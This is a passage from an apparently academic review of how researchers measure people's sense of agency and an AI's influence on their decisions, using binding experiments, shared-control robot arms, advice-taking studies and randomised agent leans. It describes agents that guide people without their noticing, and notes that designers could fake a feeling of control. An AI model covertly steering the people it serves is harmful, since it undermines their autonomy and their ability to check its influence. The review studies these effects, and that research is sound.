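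The timing half of that conclusion is shaky. People's errors depend on the length of the gap, so Didion and colleagues used a regression to predict each error from that length. The figures of -41.9 and +30.6 ms come from what was left over, so they are not plain errors like the -60 ms in the worked example. If the researchers fitted one regression to all the trials, as their description suggests, the leftovers must average about zero, and a negative figure for one gap almost guarantees a positive figure for the other. The results would then show that people judged the first gap as shorter relative to the second, but not that binding was present in one and absent in the other.

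Even the relative difference is hard to interpret. The first gap was between a key press and a voice, and the second was between a voice and a movement on the screen, so the difference may come from the senses involved. A baseline in which participants watched the computer do everything would have helped settle this.

In *Method matters*, Silver, Tatler and colleagues (2026) asked some people to estimate time gaps and others to reproduce them by pressing a key twice, all on the same online platform. The two methods gave different and sometimes opposite patterns. Where acting affected people's answers, they judged the gap after their own action to be longer than one they had only watched, the reverse of binding. Silver and colleagues attribute this partly to a flaw in their comparison, since the watched gap had a much clearer starting point, but they still advise caution about online results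 of this kind.

The ratings in the second study are more convincing because they reflected participants' actual control. Participants chose where the ghost went when they used the arrow keys, but chance decided when they used the space bar. Their time estimates did not reflect this difference. Self-reports were the better guide to actual control here, although researchers often prefer indirect measures because they distrust what people say about themselves. Didion and colleagues recommend designs that make people stop and reflect on their responsibility for what a computer does on their instructions. That may well be sensible, but neither study tested such a design.

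### What binding measures

The main evidence that binding depends on intention came from experiments with magnetic stimulation of the brain. When a magnetic pulse made people's fingers move, they judged the gap before the tone as longer than it was, according to *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* (2024). But people can't predict when such a pulse will come, and predictability affects how they perceive time. Gutzeit and colleagues note that the difference between voluntary and involuntary movements disappeared in an experiment that controlled for predictability.

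Many critics now think binding reflects perceived causation, meaning that we perceive two events as closer together in time when we think one caused the other, whether or not anybody intended it. *Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* (Suzuki and colleagues, 2019) tested this in virtual reality. People pressed a button, watched a replay of their own virtual hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. They showed as much binding for the replay as for their own action, even though they reported more agency when they acted. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2024) compared voluntary movements with passive ones that were about as predictable, and also found no difference in binding. Both kinds of movement produced shorter interval estimates than an outside event did.

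Gutzeit and colleagues had people press a key voluntarily in both conditions. In one, the key press changed the colour of a symbol. In the other, the symbols had already been changing colour, and one changed again after the key press, so the change seemed to people like one that would have happened anyway. People felt responsible only in the first condition, but they showed no difference in binding between the two. An earlier experiment with the same kind of task, but with a baseline in which people pressed nothing, had produced the usual binding effect.

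This result is a problem for anyone who uses binding to measure the sense of agency, because felt agency differed between the two conditions. It is also a problem for the causal explanation. If perceived causation shortens the gap, people should have judged it as longer when they thought their key press had done nothing, but they did not. Gutzeit and colleagues suggest instead that people compress the time between any events that seem to belong together.

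Wiesing and Zimmermann defend the link between intention and the shortening of the perceived gap between an action and its outcome. They repeated the virtual-reality comparison in three experiments with 26 people each, and in all three, people judged the gap to be shorter when they pressed the button themselves than when they watched a recorded hand press it. The average estimates were 271 ms for their own press and 335 ms for the recorded hand in the first experiment, 315 and 351 ms in the second, and 378 and 410 ms in the third. The third experiment used recordings of each participant's own movements, as Suzuki and colleagues had done. Wiesing and Zimmermann suspect that the hand-tracking device in the original study was too imprecise.

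Their results are good evidence that acting shortens the perceived gap more than watching does. They don't show that intention is responsible, because pressing a button also involves moving a hand, which watching a recording does not. Kong and colleagues ran a fairer test that kept the movement and removed the intention, and they found no difference.

Still, binding varies with details that should matter little if it were a simple sign of agency. In one experiment in Mariano and colleagues (2026), *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, people judged the gap between movement and outcome as shorter after passive movements than after active ones at two of the three delays. In another, where an avatar's hands mirrored the person's own, binding appeared only at the shortest delay. In both experiments, people reported more agency over their active movements. Binding alone is therefore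 weak evidence of how much agency people felt.

### From a key press to a considered decision

Even a perfect measure of the sense of agency would leave out most of what matters in Ines's choice between average and median wages. Suppose she presses a key to file her report and a confirmation appears 500 ms later, a gap she might judge as 440 ms. She could give the same estimate if she had used the other method, or if the agent had never mentioned the few high earners, because in each case she meant to press the key and the confirmation followed. Her reasons for choosing the method came before the keypress, perhaps days before.

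The autopilot experiment is the best reason to think that binding might also reflect something about decisions, since people's estimates depended on whether they had chosen the heading. But an agent that steers Ines without her noticing still leaves her to compare the methods, pick one and file the report, much like a participant with full operator control. Binding tends to weaken when people act on orders, which Ines has not received.

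The measure could also mislead in the other direction. If Ines had good grounds to trust the agent with a routine choice and only pressed the button, she would resemble a participant whose autopilot had chosen and entered the heading. Her estimates might suggest less agency, even though she had decided for her own reasons to let the agent choose.

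## Shared-control experiments in which the person's true share of control is known

Under shared control, a system combines a person's input with a machine's to produce one action, such as a movement of a robot arm. Because the experimenter sets the machine's share, researchers can compare how much control participants say they felt with how much they actually had. This is the most direct way to compare the two, but it tests control rather than autonomy.

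### How experimenters set the machine's share

Many robot-arm studies use a blending rule:

executed command = (1 - a) × human command + a × machine command

Here *a* is the machine's share of control, from 0 (the person does everything) to 1 (the machine does everything). Suppose a woman uses a joystick to move a robot arm straight ahead at 10 cm per second. To go directly to a can, the machine would move the arm 6 cm per second ahead and 8 to the left. With *a* at 0.25, the arm moves 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 6 = 9 cm per second ahead and 0.25 × 8 = 2 to the left. With *a* at 0.5, it moves 8 ahead and 4 to the left.

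This number is easy to set, but it's a poor measure of how much the machine decides. If the machine always copies her command, the arm goes where she wants and the machine decides nothing, whatever the value of *a*. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) therefore also measured a "disagreement angle" between the direction a person commands and the direction the arm takes, in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*. In the example, the angle is about 27° when *a* is 0.5. But it is also zero when the machine only happens to be moving in her direction and would have kept going if she had changed her mind.

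She can also steer against the machine. With *a* at 0.5, she can cancel its sideways pull by steering 6 cm per second ahead and 8 to the right, and the arm goes straight ahead. With *a* at 0.75, she would have to steer right at 24 cm per second, which she can't do if the joystick only goes up to 10. With that joystick, she has to steer harder to overrule the machine when its share rises from 0.25 to 0.5, and she can no longer overrule it at 0.75. The value of *a* also doesn't measure who chooses the goal, which in most of these experiments is the experimenter.

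Another method is to switch the person's control on and off. In *Preserved Self-Awareness following Extensive Bilateral Brain Damage*, Philippi, Feinstein and colleagues (2012) used it to study a man who had lost most of the brain regions that some theories consider essential to self-awareness. He and a group of healthy people had ten seconds to move a blue box onto a green one with a mouse. Without telling them, the researchers gave them control for 0, 30, 75, 90 or 100% of the time, with ten trials at each level. Participants then rated their control from 0 to 100. Their ratings fell steadily as true control fell, and the patient's were within the normal range at every level. People can evidently judge their share of control quite well when the rest is what the researchers call "noise" rather than help.

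### When help feels like control

Help from a computer can make it harder for people to judge their share of control. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action* (Wen, Yamashita and Asama, 2015), 17 students steered a dot into a square with the left and right arrow keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 ms, and longer delays made it harder to steer. In half the trials, whenever the dot was heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any key press that would have turned it away. It ignored about 32% of key presses at 100 ms, 44% at 400 ms and 50% at 700 ms. Yet the students rated their control higher with this help than without it at the two longer delays, and the same at the shortest. Only one student noticed that many key presses had no effect while the dot was on its way to the square.

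Wen and colleagues think that people infer control from success. On this account, the students concluded that they were steering well because they reached the square sooner. In the researchers' statistical model, help raised felt control only by improving performance. The final model fits the data perfectly, but that is to be expected because it has a path for every relationship between its variables. The pattern across delays is better evidence, because at 100 ms help improved neither performance nor felt control. But success wasn't the only influence. Students with help at 400 ms felt less in control than students without help at 100 ms, even though they did at least about as well.

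Later work supports the idea that goals matter. In *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025) had people aim at targets on a screen and showed them altered feedback. People's sense of agency depended on whether the feedback matched their goal, not on whether their movement was suitable for reaching it. *Divided Attention and Processes Underlying Sense of Agency* adds that people infer control from performance automatically but need attention to compare each action with its effect. A busy operator may therefore be especially likely to mistake a machine's help for their own skill.

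Wen's students may have been right about how much control they had. They had less control over the dot's individual turns, but they wanted the dot in the square, and the computer discarded only commands that worked against that. Similarly, someone whose word processor corrects her typing has less control over each letter but more over whether the page reads as she meant it to. The computer's help would have been a problem if a student had changed her mind and tried to steer away from the square, because it would have kept discarding her commands, but nobody in the experiment had a reason to try.

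Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, tested how much help people can receive before they stop feeling in control. In each of two experiments, 30 people used a joystick to keep a cursor on the centre of a moving bar. The computer reduced their error by a fixed percentage without their knowledge. This is the blending rule with the bar's centre as the machine's command. At 90% automation, a cursor that should have been 100 pixels off appeared 10 pixels off. In some trials the computer increased the error instead. Participants rated their control and performance from 1 to 7.

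| Computer's effect on the error | Felt control, compared with no automation | Felt performance, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 66% larger | Lower | Lower |
| 33% larger | No significant difference | Lower |
| 33% smaller | Higher | Higher |
| 66%, 80%, 85% or 90% smaller | No significant difference | Higher |
| 95% smaller | Lower | Higher |
| Removed entirely | Lower | Higher |

According to the paper's abstract, automation increased the sense of agency until the level of automation exceeded 90%. The detailed comparisons support a narrower claim, since only 33% automation produced significantly higher ratings than no automation. With 30 people per experiment, small differences between the other levels could easily have gone undetected. Even so, people with a tenth of their normal influence over the cursor felt about as much in control as people with full influence.

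Ueda and colleagues suggest that felt control drops at 95% because the cursor's path no longer resembles what people expect from their own joystick movements. It may also matter that participants were always busy, since the cursor disappeared if they held the joystick still for more than a second. By contrast, people in Berberian and colleagues' autopilot experiment had less to do at each step, and their felt agency fell each time.

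People can feel more control when their action triggers a response that doesn't affect the result. In Nakashima and Kumada (2022), *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency*, participants pressed a key to stop a moving circle near a goal. In 86% of trials the circle stopped regardless of what they did, and the researchers had told them that such trials existed. In half of these trials the circle flashed white when they pressed the key, and participants then felt more control over stopping it. A designer could use the same kind of feedback to make people feel in charge of a machine they don't actually control.

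### When a machine moves the person's muscles

Electrical muscle stimulation lets a machine move a person's muscles directly. *Preemptive Action* (Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes, 2019) used it to speed up people's reactions. In *Demonstrating preemptive reaction* (Nishida, Kasahara and Lopes, 2019), the device stimulates the muscle 160 ms after a visual signal, and the person reacts 80 ms faster than usual. According to the project page of the research laboratory Sony CSL, when people and the device make the same movement, people still feel that they started it. The full title of *Preemptive Action* describes the faster reactions as "without compromising agency", but the summary of the demonstration describes agency only as not fully compromised.

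This may be harmless for a simple reaction, because the person has already decided to respond to the signal and the device affects only the timing of her movement. But if she should press a button for a green light and do nothing for a red one, a device that stimulates her finger 160 ms after either light would make her press for red as well.

Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, report that existing stimulation techniques can't preserve agency when a person has to decide whether to act. Their device instead detects the electrical signal in the person's muscle as she begins to move, then contracts the muscle faster than she could. They found that people kept their sense of agency even when they had to make this decision. This is better than well-timed stimulation alone because the device acts only after the person has decided, so it protects her actual control as well as her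 feeling of control.

### Robot arms and household robots

With robot arms, people's sense of control has matched their true control more closely. Collier and colleagues asked 24 people to guide an arm to a small can with a joystick. The researchers set the machine's share of control to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 and did not tell participants which. After a grasp at each level, participants rated four statements on a five-point scale, including "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Their ratings fell as the machine's share rose, with most of the drop in the middle of the range. Each rated grasp was the second of a pair, and participants also judged which of the two had involved more help, or whether the help was equal. Most people could distinguish two shares that differed by 0.2 but not two that differed by 0.1.

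The arm also took shorter paths as the machine's share rose. Across all 120 grasps, longer paths went with higher felt agency (a correlation of 0.52), and Collier and colleagues conclude that there may be a trade-off between performance and the sense of agency. The correlation is weak evidence of a trade-off because the machine always headed straight for the can. Raising its share therefore shortened the path and also lowered felt agency, so the two would be correlated even if path length had no effect on how people felt.

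People kept some control even at a share of 1. The arm moved only while they pushed the joystick, so they could always stop it, and the joystick also set its speed.

Participants later chose the machine's share themselves with a dial that started at 0.5. In two thirds of trials, they didn't adjust it during the task. The average setting was at or near 0.5 in 54% of trials, but this may reflect the starting position rather than a preference for an even split.

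*Using Fitts' Law to Benchmark Assisted Human-Robot Performance* (Pan, Eden and colleagues, 2024) reports another experiment with 24 people, who moved a robot arm between targets as quickly as they could. The machine's share of control was 0, 0.4 or 0.8. According to the paper's fitted equation, reaching the hardest targets took about 2.2 seconds with no help and 1.5 seconds at a share of 0.8. People also reported less mental workload and more trust in the robot as its share rose.

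Pan and colleagues asked people how autonomous the robot seemed, rather than how much control they felt they had. The ratings correctly distinguished all three levels, but when the robot's share was 0.8, it seemed less autonomous with the hardest targets than with easier ones. People also moved their own hands faster when the robot helped more. The robot therefore influenced the human command as well as adding its own, and under the blending rule, that influence counts as the person's contribution.

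People tracked the machine's share with robot arms but not with dots and cursors, possibly because they knew more about the help in the robot-arm experiments. Collier and colleagues explained the assistance in advance and asked participants to compare its level in two grasps. Pan and colleagues announced the levels of assistance and let people practise at them. But knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because Ueda and colleagues cite an experiment in which help made people feel more in control even though they knew about it.

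The kind of help probably matters more. In the dot and cursor tasks, the computer removed people's errors, whereas the robot arm replaced a person's route with its own. Someone who meant to raise the gripper before moving it forward would have seen it move diagonally, and might reasonably have felt overruled even though it reached the right can. Collier and colleagues' disagreement angles fit this explanation, since the largest ones came from grasps where people reported little control. A good test would compare a machine that takes its own route with one that only smooths the person's.

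Who gives the machine its instructions may matter too, and this is closer to autonomy than a share of movement is. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, 21 people watched a general video of a household robot and read about four ways of controlling it. On a five-point scale, the fitted model's estimates of their expected sense of agency were 3.4 for a robot they steered themselves, 2.5 for an autonomous robot they had taught, 1.5 for an autonomous robot programmed by its manufacturer, and about 1.4 for a robot under a stranger's remote control. Both autonomous robots would have a machine share of 1 under the blending rule, but people expected to feel more in control of the one that followed their instructions.

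These participants were mostly happy to let an autonomous robot water the plants, but they wanted to control it themselves when it prepared a snack for a child with allergies. But nobody in the study used a robot, and people may be bad at predicting how they would feel when using one. Ueda's participants could feel in control of a cursor at 90% automation, which few of them would have guessed beforehand.

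### Guidance that leaves the controls alone

An agent can also change what people do without interfering with their controls. Nakahashi and Yamada (2021), in *Balancing Performance and Human Autonomy With Implicit Guidance Agent*, recruited 100 people online and analysed data from 97. In each task, a participant and an agent moved through a maze to trap one of two fleeing targets between them. The agent could work out which target they could catch, but this was hard for the participant to see because a small difference in position might let a target escape down a side passage.

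Participants worked on five tasks with each of three agents. The supportive agent assumed that the person had already picked a target and tried to help catch it. The explicitly guiding agent showed the person the best target. The implicitly guiding agent moved in a way that would let the person infer the best target, even if this meant taking a detour.

To choose its moves, the implicit agent used a simple model of how people read intentions:

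P(target | move) ∝ P(target) × P(move | target)

A person should think a target more likely if the agent's move would make sense for someone pursuing it. Suppose both targets seem equally likely at first, and the agent would take the upper detour 30% of the time if it wanted the upper target but 3% of the time if it wanted the lower one. A person who sees the agent take that detour should be about 91% sure that it wants the upper target (0.30 / 0.33). She would learn little from seeing it take the central path, which is short for both targets.

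Both kinds of guidance led people to the best target more often than the supportive agent did, with no significant difference between the two. But people felt they had more initiative with implicit guidance than with explicit guidance, as measured by only one question on a seven-point scale. The explicit agent also put extra information on the screen, which Nakahashi and Yamada think made it harder to work with, and this may have affected the answers about initiative.

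Nakahashi and Yamada argue that implicit guidance lets people keep their autonomy because they improve their plans voluntarily, but their results support this only as a claim about how people felt. Explicit guidance directed people's choices no more effectively than implicit guidance, so the difference in felt initiative doesn't reflect a difference in how much the agent influenced them.

People may have kept their autonomy in both cases. They wanted to catch a target, and the agent had information about which one they could catch. Someone who infers this from the agent's movements and follows along has a good reason for her choice, but so does someone whom the agent has told directly. Open guidance is also easier to question, because the person knows she has received it. If an agent began drawing charts of average wages before Ines had picked a method, she might follow its lead without asking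 why it used the average.

Participants gave all three agents similar ratings when asked how easily they could find the agent's target, which is some evidence that they didn't consciously read its intentions. Nakahashi and Yamada suggest that people may not have recognised the guidance as a sign of what the agent intended. If so, some of them changed their plans without knowing that the agent had led them to.

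For future studies, Nakahashi and Yamada propose counting how often people switch targets and treating frequent switches as a sign of low autonomy. That would be a mistake, since a person pursuing her own goal should switch when she realises her target is about to escape. It would be more informative to have the agent sometimes guide people towards the worse target and see whether they still followed. Even then, following could be sensible in this maze, because nobody can trap a target alone and a partner who has set off can't turn back. A fair test would need targets that people could catch by themselves.

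## Advice experiments that compare a person's answer before and after the agent speaks

A person who gives the answer an agent recommends may already have favored it. Advice experiments check for this by having the person give a first answer, receive the agent's advice and then give a final answer. Psychologists call this procedure the judge-advisor system, where the judge is the person who decides.

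If Ines had written down "average" before her agent recommended it, a researcher would know that she had not needed persuading. If she had written down "median" and then switched, the researcher would know that something had changed her answer, but not whether it was a good reason, considered deference, pressure or an omission she never noticed.

### How far people move

For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves:

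weight of advice = (final estimate - first estimate) / (advice - first estimate)

Suppose a man guesses that a jar holds 100 sweets, an agent suggests 160, and he settles on 130. His weight of advice is (130 - 100) / (160 - 100) = 0.5. It would be 0 if he had stayed at 100 and 1 if he had adopted 160. If he had reacted against the advice and dropped to 90, it would be about -0.17.

When a person and their adviser are equally good and make independent errors, it is sensible for the person to move halfway towards the advice, a weight of 0.5, because some of the errors cancel out in the average. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets covering 17,296 people and found that they moved less than that on average. They moved 32% of the way towards advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% towards neutral ones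 and 48% towards those whose descriptions suggested high quality. Giving more weight to better advisers is right for someone who treats advice as evidence. But people were responding to descriptions of the adviser, so an agent that only sounds expert could also get the higher weight.

The formula fails when the advice matches the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* excluded 0.67% of its observations for this reason, and *Belief Revision and Delusions*, a study of people with schizophrenia, excluded 2.33%. These exclusions are few, but the advice may still have made those people more confident in their first estimate. When the advice is close to the first estimate, a small change can produce a large weight. If the first estimate is 100, the advice 102 and the final estimate 105, the weight is 2.5. Researchers often replace values below 0 with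 0 and values above 1 with 1, which hides anyone who moved away from the advice.

How researchers combine the weights can matter even more. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts for an imaginary city and received recommendations labelled as coming from the city's AI system, an outside AI assistant or a human expert. The city's AI had a weight of 0.38 when the separate weights of advice were averaged, but 0.65 when a single weight was fitted to all the forecasts together. Fitting a single weight gives more influence to rounds where the advice was far from the first forecast.

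If a woman ignores advice that is 10 away from her forecast but moves 80 towards advice that is 100 away, her average weight is 0.4 but her fitted weight is 0.79. In the city experiment, the AI had more influence than the human expert by the fitted weights (0.65 against 0.55) but less by the averages (0.38 against 0.44). Weights from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

### Switching between two answers

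When people answer yes or no, they can't move partway toward the agent's answer, so researchers can use the switch rate, which is the share of people who adopt the agent's answer among those who first disagreed with it. Suppose 100 doctors judge whether a scan shows a fracture, and 60 say yes before an agent also says yes. If 10 of the other 40 then switch to yes, 70% of the doctors end up agreeing with the agent, but the switch rate is 25%.

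*Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) showed people advice only when it contradicted their answer. In a pilot with ten students, nobody had changed an answer that the advice confirmed. This design saves time, but participants learned that any advice would contradict them, which may have changed how they read it. The design also misses any effect on how sure people are. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a better procedure, asking for a confidence rating with both the first and the final prediction.

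### What the first answer does to the final one

Asking for a first answer can change how people respond to advice. According to *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, people may stay too close to their own estimate because it serves as an anchor, or because they know their own reasons better than the adviser's. Yaniv (2012) compared two groups: people who could form an opinion before seeing what others thought, and "blindfolded" participants who could not. Those with a prior opinion stuck to it and made worse use of others' opinions, but were more confident.

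That suggests a first answer makes people less ready to move, but *Pushing away from representative advice* (2015) found in five studies that people who saw the advice before forming a view adjusted away from it. Their estimates ended up close to the advice less often than those of people who had answered first. The two results may be compatible, because Yaniv's blindfolded participants had no view of their own to adjust towards, whereas people who see advice first can still work out an answer and use the advice as a starting point. People who ask a chatbot a question have rarely written down their own answer beforehand, so their reliance on it could be higher or lower than these experiments suggest.

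*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) points out that asking people for a first answer ensures they consider the question themselves and lets researchers compare the final decision with what the person or the AI would have achieved alone.

Another option is to put a long gap between the two answers. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then again two weeks later with an AI system's estimates. The AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own earlier one did. The experts became more accurate overall, but in about 7% of cases they abandoned a correct assessment after wrong advice.

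Some of those reversals might have happened without the AI. A pathologist who looks at the same image two weeks later may well give a different figure. Nobody in the experiment did the task twice unaided, so the experiment didn't measure how much people's answers change without the AI.

### When following advice is a mistake

If a question has a right answer, researchers can check whether people changed their answers when they should have. Overreliance means taking wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. The invented counts below cover 100 yes-or-no questions on which a person and an agent initially disagreed, so exactly one of them was right on each question.

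| | Agent right (60 questions) | Agent wrong (40 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Person switched to the agent's answer | 45 | 20 (overreliance) |
| Person kept the first answer | 15 (underreliance) | 20 |

The switch rate is 65%, which by itself does not measure how well the person used the advice. The overreliance rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%, and the underreliance rate is 15 out of 60, or 25%. She gets 65 answers right, compared with 60 if she had always switched and 40 if she had never switched.

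*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) defines overreliance more broadly, as following incorrect AI recommendations, which can include cases where the person would have made the same mistake alone. Suppose that on another 30 questions, her first answer was the same wrong answer the agent gave. By the broader definition, she followed wrong advice 50 times out of 70, or 71%, although the agent misled her only 20 times.

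These measures also depend on how often the adviser is right. One person might copy every answer without reading the question, while another checks the advice, accepting 80% of right answers and rejecting 80% of wrong ones. Over 100 disagreements with an adviser that is always right, the copier gets 100 right and the checker gets 80, so the copier looks like the better judge and the checker looks stubborn. If the adviser is right only half the time, the copier gets 50 and the checker still gets 80. Researchers therefore have to include wrong advice to distinguish copying from checking.

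### Experiments that plant wrong advice

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation either way. Three main experiments and a small online replication included 1,372 people. Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender".

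In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on about half of the puzzles and, when they did, followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles, while those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

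The 79.8% follow rate overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because its wrong answers were the ones people are tempted to give anyway, and Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before they consulted it. The fall in accuracy is a better guide. Accuracy fell by 14.3 percentage points across all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If access made no difference on the rest, consulting it lowered accuracy by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528), which is still a large effect.

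The follow rates are also weak evidence of how carefully people scrutinized the answers. People rejected wrong answers almost three times as often as right ones, so some must have been checking. Others may have had good reason to trust a chatbot with a puzzle. Shaw and Nave say that surrender isn't inherently irrational and that relying on a statistically better system can be the best choice.

In the second experiment, a 30-second time limit made people less accurate but did not clearly change how well they distinguished right advice from wrong. In the third, some participants could earn money for right answers and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they received, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed right advice slightly more often. The money and feedback together evidently made people more discriminating, but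 the experiment can't separate their effects.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence on feedback. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each and then updated their answers. An AI adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. The fifth conversation tested how this record affected the adviser's influence.

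When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, a helpful adviser persuaded them 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the helpful adviser persuaded them 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. So people did withdraw their trust from a bad adviser, which is one sign of considered deference, but only when they were told the correct answers. Four conversations in which the adviser argued only for false answers were not enough on their own. This is worrying for choices like Ines's, where no answer key exists.

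*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) has the largest set of planted errors. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to get wrong, and the model they used almost always got them wrong.

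| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI answers on request | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| 2: money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| 3: no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| 3: money at stake, with reminders | 41% | 8% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| 4: AI answer always shown, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

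With no money at stake, people without AI were right 27.5% of the time and people with it 9.2%. Average confidence, which only the second experiment measured, was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. People with AI gave more answers in total but fewer correct ones, so the advice must have replaced some answers that people would otherwise have got right. Since nobody gave an answer before seeing the advice, the comparison between groups can't identify whose correct answers were replaced.

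Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the fall in "I don't know" answers can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the tool was unreliable, but the participants had no way of knowing that. They probably expected an AI to know a small detail in a film, and someone who has just received a plausible answer has less reason to say she doesn't know.

Participants with money at stake gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so they should have answered whenever they thought they were more likely right than wrong. In the second experiment, their average confidence with AI was 73.5, and a person that confident would expect to gain about 5 cents by answering (0.735 × 10 - 0.265 × 10 = 4.7). Their willingness to answer fitted their confidence, so their mistake was being far too confident. People without AI had an average confidence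 of 37.7 but declined only 21% of the time, so they guessed more than their own confidence justified.

Money made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, it reduced requests for advice from 5.27 to 4.53 out of six and raised accuracy with AI from 11% to 16%. The researchers had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but they found no sign of this in any of the three experiments that tested it. They note that they used only one kind of question and that people might behave differently with an AI that is usually right.

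Confidence was a poor warning sign in these experiments, and people's opinion of an adviser may also be a poor guide to its influence on them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from AI, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor how much they relied on the advice. Researchers using only a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the label changed the advice's influence.

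### Influence beyond the treatments an AI names

In complicated decisions, advice can also lead people to an option that the agent never mentioned. The measures described so far miss this influence because they count only movement towards the agent's answer. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) looked for it among 228 critical care physicians in the United States. The physicians had to decide how much fluid to give for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and whether to use vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

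Each physician read four to six difficult cases based on real patients and chose among 14 to 16 treatment plans. An AI system gave advice on all but one randomly chosen case. The physicians' decisions on these unaided cases served as the comparison, so no one had to give an answer before seeing the advice. Depending on the group, the AI recommended one treatment, listed two or three options to consider, or listed one to three options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had rated every plan beforehand without seeing the AI's output.

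The recommendations were often poor. Physicians who always followed them would have chosen a best-rated plan only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw them chose a best-rated plan 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for unaided physicians, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

To find out how physicians had done so much better than the advice, Sivaraman and colleagues arranged the plans on a grid, with fluids along one side and vasopressors along the other. They counted a plan as adjacent to the AI's if it matched on one treatment and was one step away on the other. For example, a physician might accept the advice about fluids but add a vasopressor.

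| Plan chosen | Unaided | With a recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent plan, all cases | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| An adjacent plan, good advice | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent plan, poor advice | 25.5% | 38.8% |

The acceptance rate alone doesn't show how much the AI influenced physicians. They took its plan in 26.8% of decisions, but unaided physicians chose the same plan 8% of the time, so not all of the 26.8% was due to the AI. The advice also seems to have changed some of the decisions that didn't follow it. Adjacent plans were about equally common overall with and without AI, because a fall when the advice was good offset a rise when it was poor. The rise was not significant by itself (p = 0.09), but the difference between the two shifts was (p < 0.001).

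The acceptance rate is also a poor measure of how much warnings influenced physicians. When the AI told physicians to avoid a good plan, they chose it 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for unaided physicians. About 96% complied with the warning, but most would have chosen something else anyway, so the harm was the drop of 11 percentage points.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that advice which clashed with physicians' own judgement made them reconsider the case and then adapt the recommendation. If so, the physicians reasoned about the AI's plan, which leaves their autonomy intact. But the researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and physicians may simply have chosen a plan between their own and the AI's. When the advice was poor, plans adjacent to it were much more likely to be among the best than plans further away, so in these six cases a mechanical compromise could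 have looked like careful reasoning.

The physicians' comments offer some support for the more flattering explanation, but only seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient. One of the seven attributed the extra effort to feeling that someone was watching and judging the decision, so that physician may have reasoned more carefully while feeling less free.

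## Randomised trials in which chance decides what the agent favours

Most advice experiments require the participant's initial answer or a correct answer. An analyst like Ines may have neither, but researchers can still test whether an agent determines such choices if they randomise what it favours.

### How a coin flip reveals influence

Suppose 100 analysts face Ines's choice, each with their own agent. For each analyst, the researchers flip a coin and secretly instruct the agent to favour the average on heads and the median on tails. The option the agent is told to favour is its lean. Because only the coin decides each lean, the two groups of analysts should have similar skills, opinions and data. If their choices differ by more than chance would explain, the leans caused the difference.

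The lean effect is the size of that difference:

lean effect = share choosing A when the agent favours A - share choosing A when the agent favours B

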